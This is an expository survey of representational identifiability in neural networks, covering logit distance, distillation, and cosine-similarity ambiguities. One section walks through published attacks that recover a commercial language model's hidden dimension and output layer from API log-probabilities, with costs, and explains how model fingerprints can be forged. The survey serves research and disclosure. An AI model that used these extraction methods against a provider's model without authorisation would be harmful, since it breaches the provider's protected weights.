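Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that the divergence between two networks' output distributions can be as small as we like while no matrix relates their context vectors. In their construction, all unembedding vectors have the same length ρ, and each context vector lies closest in angle to the unembedding vector of its most likely label. The second network has the same unembedding vectors but assigns them to different labels. Each context vector moves with its label's unembedding vector, keeping its length and its angle to that vector. As ρ grows, both networks give the same label a probability approaching 1 for each input, so the divergence goes to zero. The context vectors do not depend on ρ, so if no matrix relates them at one value of ρ, none does at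 any other value.

An example with four labels and two-dimensional vectors is enough to show this. In each of two image classifiers, every photo's context vector is the entry listed below for its label, and the label's unembedding vector is ρ times that entry.

| Label | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| bus | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

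Network 2 swaps the positions of dog and car. In Network 1, cat photos and car photos have opposite context vectors. Multiplying opposite vectors by any matrix keeps them opposite, but in Network 2 the vectors for cat and car photos are at a right angle, so no matrix can turn one network's context vectors into the other's.

| ρ | Probability of the right label (both networks) | Divergence | Log-odds of dog against car for a cat photo (Network 1, Network 2) |
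|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.18 | 2, −2 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 5, −5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 | 10, −10 |
| 20 | 0.999999996 | 0.00000004 | 20, −20 |

The networks increasingly disagree about whether a cat photo looks more like a dog or a car as the divergence approaches zero. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated their own version of the construction, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18, while the mean canonical correlation between the context vectors stayed at or below 0.001.

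Two classifiers can therefore both have a loss close to zero on data where each input has one correct label, even though no matrix maps one's context vectors to the other's. Text is a less extreme case, because many contexts have several plausible next tokens and the divergence constrains the odds among those. The theorem shows only that such pairs of networks exist, and training might rarely produce them.

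Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on the ten labels of CIFAR-10, with two-dimensional context vectors. The cluster of truck photos lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two runs had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This closely resembles the permutation in the proof, but the divergence between the runs was about 1.1, far from zero. The experiment therefore shows that equally good networks can have dissimilar vectors, which is a weaker finding than the theorem's. Each cluster also has few neighbours when ten classes share two dimensions, and it's not clear how often larger networks end up with clusters in different arrangements.

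### Distances that count every label

Nielsen and colleagues propose a different measure, the log-likelihood variance distance. For each label, they take the log-probability in both networks and divide it by a scale, which is the standard deviation across inputs of that label's log-odds against a pivot label. They then subtract one network's value from the other's and ask how much the result varies across inputs. If it doesn't vary, the two networks' log-probabilities rise and fall together. They do the same for the pivot's log-probability, and again with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged, and the distance is the largest standard deviation they find. (Two further terms compare the scales themselves, but with a weight of 10⁻⁵ in the experiments.)

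Suppose this distance is at most ε. The log-odds of d labels against the pivot are a linear function of h(x), so we can compare the two networks in these coordinates. We use a dissimilarity score between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the two sets of vectors match up to a rotation and a rescaling of each coordinate. Under some conditions on the spread of the vectors, Nielsen and colleagues prove that the score is at most 2dε, and that the same bound holds for the unembedding vectors. Since the score can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if 2dε is less than 1. With 768 dimensions, this requires ε to be below 0.00065. With two dimensions, ε must be below 0.25, but the distance between the two CIFAR-10 runs was 1.55.

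Outside that range, smaller distances still seem to go with more similar vectors. On a toy problem, they trained 20 small networks at each of several widths to sort points in the plane by angle into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. As the hidden layers widened from 16 to 256 units, the networks' distributions moved closer together by this measure and their vectors became more similar. This agrees with the trend Roeder and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

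*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up from largely the same group, uses a simpler distance. Centre the unembedding vectors of both networks, so that the logits in every context sum to zero, and compare the logits directly:

d_logit² = the average over inputs x of Σ_y [ h(x)·u_y − h′(x)·u′_y ]²

The centred logits depend only on the probabilities, so the distance does too. For each input, the sum equals the squared difference between the two networks' log-odds, added up over all pairs of labels and divided by V. A pair of very unlikely labels therefore counts as much as a pair of likely ones.

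A small logit distance does guarantee similar vectors. The mean canonical correlation between the context vectors is at least

1 − d_logit² / (d·μ),

where μ is the variance of the first network's logits along the weakest of the d directions in which they vary. In the photo example, d_logit² is 2ρ² and μ is ρ², so the bound is 0 for every ρ. (The actual correlation is 0.5.) Unlike the divergence, the logit distance gives no false reassurance as ρ grows.

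Canonical correlation treats the context vectors and the unembedding vectors separately, and two networks can score 1 on both without having the same probabilities. The follow-up therefore adds a measure based on the recipe from the exact theorem, which computes A from the difference vectors of d labels. If the probabilities differ slightly, each choice of labels gives a slightly different matrix. The new measure averages the squared error in predicting h(x) from h′(x) over all the choices, and takes the square root. It is zero exactly when the networks are equivalent, and it is at most

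√(2d / (V − 1)) · d_logit / σ,

where σ is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices of difference vectors. If some choice of d labels has nearly dependent difference vectors, σ is tiny and the bound is loose.

Could we get the same guarantees from a small divergence after all? The logit distance always controls the divergence, since d_logit² is at least twice as large. To go the other way, every probability in both networks must be at least some τ, with τ below a third. Then

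d_logit² ≤ 4 (log τ)² / τ · KL.

Dividing by τ makes this bound nearly useless for a language model. With 50,000 tokens, a generous probability floor of one in a million, and a divergence of 0.01, it limits the logit distance to about 2,800. The floor alone already limits the distance to about 3,100. A better proof is unlikely to make the bound useful, because *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* shows that its dependence on τ is tight up to logarithmic factors.

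### What a student network keeps of its teacher

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually by minimizing the divergence between their output distributions. If that divergence can be small even when the networks' vectors differ greatly, a student could match the teacher's outputs but lose concepts that were easy to read from the teacher's context vectors.

In Network 1 of the photo classifiers, the two coordinates of h(x) sum to 1 for both animals and −1 for both vehicles, so a linear probe separates animals from vehicles perfectly. In Network 2, the origin is the midpoint between the two animals and also between the two vehicles, so no straight line separates the two groups, even when the divergence is 0.00000004.

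A small enough logit distance, d_logit, rules this out. Suppose a linear probe (a linear layer followed by a softmax) can read a concept's probabilities from the first network's context vectors. Then the best linear probe on the second network has a divergence of at most ½‖B‖²·d_logit² from those probabilities. The matrix B expresses the probe directions as combinations of the unembedding vectors, and ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can stretch a vector. This factor is large for concepts that lie along directions in which the unembedding vectors barely vary.

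The follow-up compares students trained on the divergence with students trained on the absolute or squared differences between logits. It uses a synthetic problem with seven labels and d = 2, the CIFAR-100 photographs with d = 50, and SUB, a set of generated bird images with 33 species labels and d = 10. Each bird image also has one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour, and the teachers learned to predict this attribute linearly along with the species. The results are averages over five teachers with five students each.

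| Data | Student trained on | Label accuracy | Correlation with teacher | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 | |
| Synthetic | Absolute logit differences | 99.9% | 0.999 | |
| CIFAR-100 | Divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 | |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit differences | 49.2% | 0.77 | |
| SUB | Divergence | 93% | 0.42 | 6% |
| SUB | Absolute logit differences | 92% | 0.99 | 75% |

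Students trained on squared differences scored about the same. On SUB, the students trained on the divergence named the species slightly better than their teachers, who got 91%, but a linear classifier could hardly read the attributes from the students' context vectors. The classifier got 92% with the teachers' vectors, and guessing would get 3%.

On the synthetic data and on SUB, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize that divergence, so part of their advantage may come from easier optimization. CIFAR-100 is the better test because the paper reports no such advantage in divergence there, and the gap in correlation is still large. None of the experiments uses a language model.

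Even the good students' attribute accuracy fell by 17 points, although their mean correlation with the teacher on SUB was 0.99. An average over all directions can be high even when the few directions that a concept depends on have changed. Matching logits also forces the student to copy the teacher's ranking of labels that almost never occur, even if that ranking is mostly noise.

### Layers before the last

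Everything so far concerns the context vector just before the output layer, but much interpretability work studies earlier layers. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about these in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. They split a network at some layer into a part f, which computes a hidden vector, and a part g, which turns it into the output. They assume that two trained networks have both reached the exact minimum of the loss and that all such networks compute identical outputs. The theorem also requires that the hidden vectors fill a bounded convex region, and that g is smooth, maps different hidden vectors to different outputs, and stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L.

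Under these assumptions, we can run one network's later layers forwards and the other's backwards, which gives a map from the first network's hidden vectors to the second's. This map changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)², and a map that nearly preserves distances must be close to a rigid motion, meaning a rotation or reflection with a translation. The hidden vectors therefore agree up to a rigid motion, with an error of at most

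c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the region and c depends only on the dimension. A rigid motion preserves angles, and it is the assumption about distances that secures them.

That assumption would have to hold almost exactly. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so the error bound is smaller than the diameter of the whole region only if L is below about 0.0014. The later layers would have to preserve distances to within about 0.14%, and c does not get smaller in higher dimensions. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that common regularization methods push networks towards preserving distances, but acknowledge that the condition is hard to test.

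The theorem assumes that the two networks' probabilities are identical, so the error here does not come from a difference between them. The application to language models also has a problem. Nelson and colleagues treat the last layer's context vectors as the outputs, and the proof requires identical outputs. But even two perfectly trained networks share those vectors only up to an invertible matrix, which may stretch distances by any amount. Using the centred logits as outputs would repair the argument, but then the unembedding matrix would also have to nearly preserve distances.

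The experiments by Nelson and colleagues support the general idea mostly in autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct their input. In small autoencoders for handwritten digits, the hidden vectors of separate runs matched better when the decoder distorted distances less. For two runs of the language model Pythia-160M, the average error was 15% of the diameter after the best rigid motion with rescaling, and 13% after the best linear map. These errors are for the last hidden layer, so they don't test the claim about earlier layers, and they were measured on the same data used to fit the maps. Since the diameter is the largest distance between any two vectors, 13% of it may be a large part of the typical distance between vectors.

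### Moving a concept direction to another training run

Suppose we find a probe direction w in one training run and want to use it in another. If the two runs gave identical probabilities and met the diversity condition, we could compute A from the unembedding vectors and use Aw. We would multiply a steering vector, which we add to h(x), by A⁻ᵀ instead, because it changes as the context vectors do.

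With real runs, we have to estimate the matrix, for example by regressing one run's context vectors on the other's for a shared set of texts. Neither a similar loss nor a small divergence guarantees a good fit. If the runs share a vocabulary, we can compute the logit distance between them, and a small value would be much better evidence. For a hidden layer, we have no comparable guarantee from nearly equal probabilities.

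This doesn't mean that transfer usually fails. Roeder and colleagues found fairly similar last-layer vectors across the GPT-2 models, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* suggests that something else about training, perhaps its early phase, may favour similar vectors. But whether a given direction survives has to be tested by applying the transferred probe to labelled texts not used to fit the matrix, because a single concept can be lost even when the average correlation is high.

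For a direction built from token vectors, such as u_a − u_b, one can also check how varied the texts are in which both tokens are plausible, because a small divergence constrains the difference only along the context vectors of those texts. "He" and "she" are both plausible in many kinds of sentences, so their difference should be more stable across runs than the difference between two rare surnames.

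## Recovering a language model's output layer from its answers

Comparing two training runs requires access to both sets of vectors, which customers of a commercial language model don't have. They send text through an API, an interface for other programs, and get back tokens, sometimes with log-probabilities. But if probabilities determine the unembedding vectors up to a shift and an invertible matrix, it should be possible to compute the vectors from the answers alone, up to the same shift and matrix. Two teams tested this on OpenAI's models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the output layers of two models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated the number of dimensions in another in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

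### The rank of a table of logits

The logits for n contexts form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The entry for context x and token y is h(x)·u_y, so the table is the product of an n × d matrix of context vectors and a d × V matrix of unembedding vectors. A product can't have a higher rank than either factor, so the table's rank is at most d, however many contexts and tokens it covers. If the context vectors and the unembedding vectors each span the d-dimensional space, the rank of a large enough table is exactly d, so anyone who sees enough logits can work out d.

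Commercial APIs don't show logits, but some report log-probabilities:

log p(y | x) = h(x)·u_y − c(x), where c(x) = log Σ_k exp(h(x)·u_k)

Within a context, c(x) is the same for every token, so subtracting it adds a multiple of the row (1, 1, …, 1) to each row of the table. This raises the rank by at most one, so the limit on the rank becomes d + 1. *Sigsoftmax* (Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2018) proves this and shows that the limit stays at d if some vector has a dot product of 1 with every unembedding vector. The earlier example with tokens at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) meets this condition, because (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with each of them.

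Log-probabilities determine each context's logits only up to an added constant. This is shift invariance again, because adding the same vector to every unembedding vector changes each context's logits only by such a constant. Subtracting each row's mean from a table of log-probabilities gives the logits of the centred unembedding vectors. Marconato and colleagues call the rank of this centred table the effective complexity, and it equals d when the diversity condition holds.

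Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, show that rounding on a real computer can expose information about the lost constant, so that sets of logits with identical log-probabilities become distinguishable. They evaluated the recovery of logits on 11 public checkpoints from seven model families. Knowing the constants would determine the shift but not A, because A leaves the logits unchanged. In a separate experiment, they recovered a small model's output layer from its choice of tokens alone, again only up to an unknown invertible matrix.

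Researchers first studied the rank limit as a weakness of language models, and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named it the softmax bottleneck. If the true log-probabilities of a language form a table of rank above d + 1, no choice of vectors can match them in every context. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that the bottleneck partly limits what models can express. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) bounds the effect by fitting an unconstrained table of rank d to observed next-token frequencies, but leaves open whether the low-rank structure persists in larger samples. Sample size matters because a table with fewer than d rows can't exceed the limit anyway. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the bottleneck also hampers training,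 since the error signal for V logits must pass back into the network through d dimensions.

### Four tokens in two dimensions

The tokens a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, −1) and f = (1, 1) from the running example are enough to carry out a recovery by hand.

| h(x) | Logits of a, b, c, f | Log-probabilities | Centred logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, −3, 3 | −2.41, −1.41, −6.41, −0.41 | 0.25, 1.25, −3.75, 2.25 |
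| (1, 0) | 1, 0, −1, 1 | −0.92, −1.92, −2.92, −0.92 | 0.75, −0.25, −1.25, 0.75 |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2, −4, 4 | −2.24, −2.24, −8.24, −0.24 | 1, 1, −5, 3 |

The third row of logits is the sum of the first two, so the logits have rank 2. In the log-probabilities, the third row is the sum of the first two plus 1.09 in every column. The row (1, 1, 1, 1) is not a combination of the first two, so the rank is 3. Centring each row removes the constant and brings the rank back to 2.

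Now suppose an outsider has only the last column. They can declare the first two context vectors to be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each token's unembedding vector then consists of its centred logits in those two contexts:

a = (0.25, 0.75), b = (1.25, −0.25), c = (−3.75, −1.25), f = (2.25, 0.75)

This model reproduces every probability in the table when its third context vector is (1, 1). Its unembedding vectors are the true centred ones multiplied by a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (1, 0). Those rows are the true context vectors, which the outsider doesn't know.

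The cosine between the differences a − b and a − c is 0.32 for the true vectors and −0.32 for the recovered ones. But f − c = ⅔(a − c) + ⅔(b − c) in both, as it must in every equivalent version.

### Results on open and commercial models

Rounding errors give a real table full rank, so both teams looked at its singular values, which measure how far the table extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The singular values drop sharply after the d-th. Carlini and colleagues first tried this method on models with public weights.

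| Model | True d | d found | Error in the unembedding matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

The error is the root-mean-square difference between the true and recovered matrices, after choosing the d × d matrix that brings them closest. A randomly initialized model differs from the true weights by 0.02, which is 33 to 670 times the recovery error. Fitting the d × d matrix can't explain this gap, because even for LLaMA 65B, with 8,192 dimensions and 32,000 tokens, it would remove only about a quarter of the squared error of an unrelated matrix.

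The method finds 757 dimensions for GPT-2 Small instead of 768 because, at low numerical precision, the model's context vectors use only 757 directions. At higher precision all 768 appear, though about a dozen of the singular values are far smaller than the rest. The context vectors span the whole space, but their components in some directions are so small that rounding hides them.

The team then tested five models that OpenAI was selling on 1 January 2024, with its permission.

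| Model | d found | Cost of finding d | Error in the unembedding matrix | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

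OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and asked the team not to publish two of them. The paper's text reports recovering the whole layer for all five models, but its notes explain that the team did this only for ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights.

Finlayson and colleagues independently had the same idea. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and found a drop in the singular values somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the rank. For that guess to be right, at least about 500 of the outputs, or one in twelve, would have to be faulty. Carlini and colleagues withheld their figures for gpt-3.5-turbo, so the dimension can't be confirmed from either paper.

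After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their results privately, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make such recoveries harder or more expensive. Lower numerical precision alone would not have helped, since storing LLaMA 7B's weights in 8 or 4 bits made no meaningful difference to the dimension found. Carlini and colleagues also showed how a provider could mislead outsiders about a model's dimension. They made GPT-2 Small look 1,024-dimensional, with little effect on its predictions, by appending random numbers to the context vectors and small extra weights to the unembedding vectors. Finlayson and colleagues would prefer that providers leave the access open, because it lets customers check which model they are getting.

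### How normalization narrows the unknown matrix

Knowing that the model is a standard transformer does not let an outsider determine A. The earlier argument that A is undetermined added a matrix multiplication that a standard transformer lacks, but Carlini and colleagues show that the extra step is unnecessary. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so one can multiply every layer's output weights by an invertible matrix and every layer's input weights by that matrix's inverse. The result is a transformer of the same shape with the same logits but different unembedding vectors.

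This works for any invertible matrix only if the network has no normalization, but almost all language models have it. A common form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. We can move those weights into the unembedding vectors, so that the context vectors all have the same length and lie on a sphere. An invertible matrix generally stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. Someone who has recovered the vectors up to an unknown matrix can fit the ellipsoid and undo the stretching, leaving only a rotation or reflection unknown. This reduces the number of free parameters from d² to d(d − 1)/2. Carlini and colleagues prove that it can't fall further for RMSNorm, because rotating a vector before normalization has the same effect as rotating it afterwards.

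The ellipsoid therefore determines the cosines that the probabilities alone do not, but only if we also assume that the context vectors lie on a sphere.

Fitting the ellipsoid takes a lot of computation. Describing its shape alone takes d(d + 1)/2 numbers, or 8.4 million when d is 4,096, and the computing time grows as d⁶. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method only on Pythia-14M. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) recovered the ellipsoid accurately for a model with a million parameters and 64 dimensions, apart from slightly underestimating its size in each direction. Going from 64 to 4,096 dimensions would multiply the fitting time by about 69 billion.

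LayerNorm, the other common form of normalization, can be detected from the rank of the table of logits. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates before rescaling, which confines the vectors to d − 1 dimensions, and then usually adds a fixed bias vector that restores the rank to d. Subtracting the average row from the table cancels the bias, so the rank drops by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in GPT-2, Pythia, ada and babbage, but not in LLaMA.

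Both teams suggest further assumptions that might narrow A. Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2024 that all unembedding vectors might have roughly the same length, which would also determine them up to a rotation. This is less secure than assuming that context vectors lie on a sphere, because the architecture doesn't force unembedding vectors to have equal lengths. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a provider stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits, only one choice of matrix should turn the recovered weights into permitted values. This could in principle remove even the rotational ambiguity, but finding the right matrix is computationally hard in general.

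### The output space as a signature

The set of outputs a model can produce is identifiable even though the individual vectors are not. The centred logits of a context sum to zero, so they form a point in a space of V − 1 dimensions, and all the points a model can produce lie in a d-dimensional subspace of it. Centred logits depend only on the probabilities, so equivalent networks share the same subspace. Specifying this subspace takes d(V − 1 − d) numbers, which is the number of degrees of freedom that the probabilities determine when the context vectors are learned. For the four tokens above, the subspace is a plane in three dimensions, specified by the same two numbers that locate f, two thirds and two thirds.

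The subspace can also identify a model, because two models' subspaces rarely share more than a small part. Finlayson and colleagues compared an output of Pythia-70M from training step 120,000 with the subspaces of many saved versions of Pythia models. The output fitted only the subspace of the version that produced it, not those of the versions saved just before and after. They also propose using the subspace to infer how a provider has updated a model. If the logits change but the subspace stays the same, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. Retraining the whole model changes the subspace too. The test can miss a copied model, since a little retraining of the output layer is enough to change the subspace.

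*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists this method among those that rely on fingerprints models have without anyone adding them, and mentions a version adapted to lightly retrained models. But such a fingerprint is easy to forge, because anyone who has recovered a model's subspace can move another model's logits into it.

The ellipsoid is much harder to fake, and Finlayson and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes using it as a signature. It too is the same for every equivalent network, because it consists of logits. They took outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss, and moved each model's outputs into the others' subspaces, as a forger would. The outputs were always closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 from the version saved just before it.

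This security depends on how hard it is to fit the ellipsoid, and the paper acknowledges that there may be an easier way to forge points on it. Checking a signature requires knowing the ellipsoid, and anyone who knows it can produce points on it. The signature is in the full list of next-token probabilities, so copied text alone doesn't contain it.

### Low rank beyond the output layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, because those layers are nonlinear. Later work has instead looked for simple structure in a model's behaviour over longer stretches of text. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) studies a larger table, with a row for each opening text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the opening and the continuation. For modern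 language models, the whole table is close to low rank. The output layer doesn't guarantee this. It limits the columns for any one continuation to rank at most d, but it doesn't limit the rank of the whole table in this way, because every continuation changes the context vector.

This has led to research on learning a model's behaviour with mathematical guarantees. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studied the problem for a class of models that generalizes hidden Markov models, an older and simpler type of language model. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) studies the version for logits. It cites a proof that a model whose larger table has low rank is essentially equivalent to an input-switched affine network, which keeps a state vector and updates it with a matrix and a translation that depend on each new token. Recovering such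 a network would give a working imitation of the model, but its state vector, like h(x), could still be linearly reparameterized without changing the outputs.

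## Cosine similarity between the vectors for "dog" and "cat"

Anyone who has a model's weights can measure the cosine between two tokens' unembedding vectors, and this is a popular measurement. In a March 2026 working paper, Nielsen argues against explaining a cosine of 0.95 between "dog" and "cat" by saying that the two words occur in similar contexts and so the model gives them similar probabilities. A second model can give every token the same probability as the first model does in every context, yet have a cosine of −1 between "dog" and "cat", and a third such model can have a cosine of 1.

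### Moving the origin

The proof needs only shift invariance. Take any two different unembedding vectors u_a and u_b. Adding −(u_a + u_b)/2 to every unembedding vector turns these two into

(u_a − u_b)/2 and (u_b − u_a)/2,

which point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. Adding (u_b − 3u_a)/2 to every vector instead turns them into

(u_b − u_a)/2 and 3(u_b − u_a)/2,

which point the same way, so their cosine is 1.

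Shifting all the vectors by the same amount is equivalent to moving the origin. The cosine between "dog" and "cat" is −1 if the origin is halfway between the two vectors, 1 if it is on the line through them but beyond either end, and can take any value in between if it is off the line. From an origin very far away, all the vectors lie in nearly the same direction, so a long enough shift brings every pair's cosine close to 1.

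Nielsen works through an example with five labels in two dimensions. Here the first two labels are called "dog" and "cat".

| | Original | Shifted by (−0.75, −0.75) | Shifted by (−1.25, −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0.5) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) |
| cat | (0.5, 1) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.75, 0.75) |
| label 2 | (−1, 0.4) | (−1.75, −0.35) | (−2.25, 0.15) |
| label 3 | (−0.8, −0.8) | (−1.55, −1.55) | (−2.05, −1.05) |
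| label 4 | (0.9, −1.2) | (0.15, −1.95) | (−0.35, −1.45) |
| Cosine of dog and cat | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| Cosine of dog and label 3 | −0.95 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Lengths of dog and cat | 1.12, 1.12 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35, 1.06 |

All three versions give the same probabilities. The lengths of single vectors are as arbitrary as the cosines, since a shift can move one token's vector to the origin. The last column shows that a cosine of 1 doesn't imply similar probabilities. In the context (−10, 10), the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" are 10, so "cat" is about 22,000 times as likely.

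Nielsen rules out two other common measures. The dot product of two unembedding vectors can change sign under a shift. A shift doesn't change the distance between them, but that distance doubles if we double all the unembedding vectors and halve the context vectors.

### What centring leaves open

Centring gives every shifted version the same vectors, so it removes this ambiguity. Nielsen's next example shows that the cosines of centred vectors can still mislead:

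u_0 = (1.4, −1), u_1 = (1.4, 1), u_2 = (−0.9, 0.3), u_3 = (−1, 0), u_4 = (−0.9, −0.3)

The vectors for labels 2 and 4 have a cosine of 0.8, but the two labels tie for the highest probability only when all five labels do. They are equally likely only if h(x)·(u_2 − u_4) = 0, which means that h(x) = (t, 0) for some number t. The logits of labels 2 and 4 are then −0.9t, that of label 3 is −t, and those of labels 0 and 1 are 1.4t. Label 3 therefore has the highest probability if t is negative, labels 0 and 1 do if t is positive, and all five labels tie if t = 0.

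Pairs of labels with much lower cosines can tie for the highest probability. Labels 0 and 1, with a cosine of 0.3, tie in the context (1, 0). Labels 1 and 2, with a cosine of −0.6, tie in the context (−0.7, 2.3), where each has probability 0.36.

Two labels can tie for first place, with all others behind, only if their vectors are joined by an edge of the smallest convex polygon that contains all the vectors. Label 3 is a corner between labels 2 and 4, so no edge joins 2 and 4. Shifts and invertible matrices turn edges into edges, so whether an edge joins two labels is a fact about the model's behaviour, but the cosine doesn't show it.

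Taken alone, this failure is fairly mild. In the context (−1, 0), labels 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30, so the high cosine goes with similar probabilities there. The more basic problem is that the cosine of 0.8 is arbitrary. Multiplying the five centred vectors by A = diag(1, 3), and the context vectors by its inverse transpose, keeps the mean at zero and all the probabilities the same, but the cosine between labels 2 and 4 falls to 0. Centring does not remove the freedom to choose A, which, as we have already seen, also affects the angles between difference vectors.

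Nielsen also tries fixing the lengths. The six vectors (±0.95, 0.31), (±0.95, −0.31) and (±1, 0), rounded to two decimals, have length 1 and sum to zero. (The paper omits two of the minus signs.) The vectors (−0.95, 0.31) and (−0.95, −0.31) have a cosine of 0.8 but can't tie for first place, because (−1, 0) lies between them. The vectors (−0.95, 0.31) and (0.95, 0.31) can tie for first place, even though their cosine is −0.8.

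### Word vectors and recommendations

*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) studies the same problem in word2vec and GloVe, older methods that learn one vector per word from the words that appear near it. Both methods train the word vectors only through dot products with a second set of vectors, so linear reparameterization applies to them too. However, benchmarks usually score word vectors by comparing their cosines with human judgements of word similarity.

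An invertible d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 − 1 degrees of freedom besides rotations and overall rescaling, which don't affect cosines. Varying these remaining degrees of freedom changes the cosines without changing the training objective. For 300-dimensional vectors there are 45,149 of them, whereas WordSim-353, a standard benchmark, has 353 word pairs.

Carrington and colleagues took trained vectors and looked for 300 scale factors, one per coordinate, that would raise the benchmark score. On WordSim-353, the correlation with human judgements rose from 0.65 to 0.84 for word2vec and from 0.60 to 0.76 for GloVe. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the rescaled vectors are better, because they fitted the factors to the test data. They also tried a change that involves no fitting, replacing each set of vectors with an equivalent one whose coordinates, taken across all words, are uncorrelated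 and equally large. GloVe's correlation rose to 0.64 and word2vec's fell to 0.59, so GloVe now scored higher. A comparison between the two methods can therefore depend on which equivalent version each one produces.

*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) shows that fixing d linearly independent vectors in advance determines the matrix and so identifies all the other vectors. Separate fits can then be compared coordinate by coordinate, but the cosines still depend on the positions chosen for those d vectors.

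Recommender systems use the same kind of model. They learn a vector for every user and every item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) compares two ways of penalizing large values during training. One penalizes the predictions themselves. We can then rescale any coordinate of the item vectors and undo this in the user vectors without changing the predictions or the penalty. When there are as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. Another gives quite different cosines with the same predictions.

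The other penalty applies to the two sets of vectors separately. It leaves only rotations free, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity. They also suggest comparing the model's predictions instead of the learned vectors. For a language model, this would mean comparing two tokens' centred logits over a set of contexts. The result depends on the contexts, but it's the same in every equivalent version of the model.

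### What training does to the shift

However, training returns a particular matrix of unembedding vectors, not a random choice among the equivalent ones, so its angles might be meaningful even though other matrices would give the same probabilities. Carrington and colleagues' results offer some support for this. When they multiplied the trained GloVe vectors by 1,000 random matrices, the original vectors scored better than most of the random versions. To judge whether the angles are meaningful, we need to know what determines the shift and A during training.

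For the shift, the answer begins with the gradient of the loss. If the correct token in context x is t, the gradient with respect to u_y is

(p(y | x) − 1) h(x) for y = t, and p(y | x) h(x) for every other token.

These gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary because the probabilities sum to 1. In the running example with h = (1, 2), the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.268, 0.727 and 0.005. If a is correct, the gradients are −0.732h, 0.727h and 0.005h. Plain gradient descent subtracts the same multiple of each gradient from its vector, so the mean of the vectors does not change during training. With random starting values of mean zero, the mean vector for 50,000 tokens is only about 0.4% as long as a typical vector, so the trained vectors are very nearly centred.

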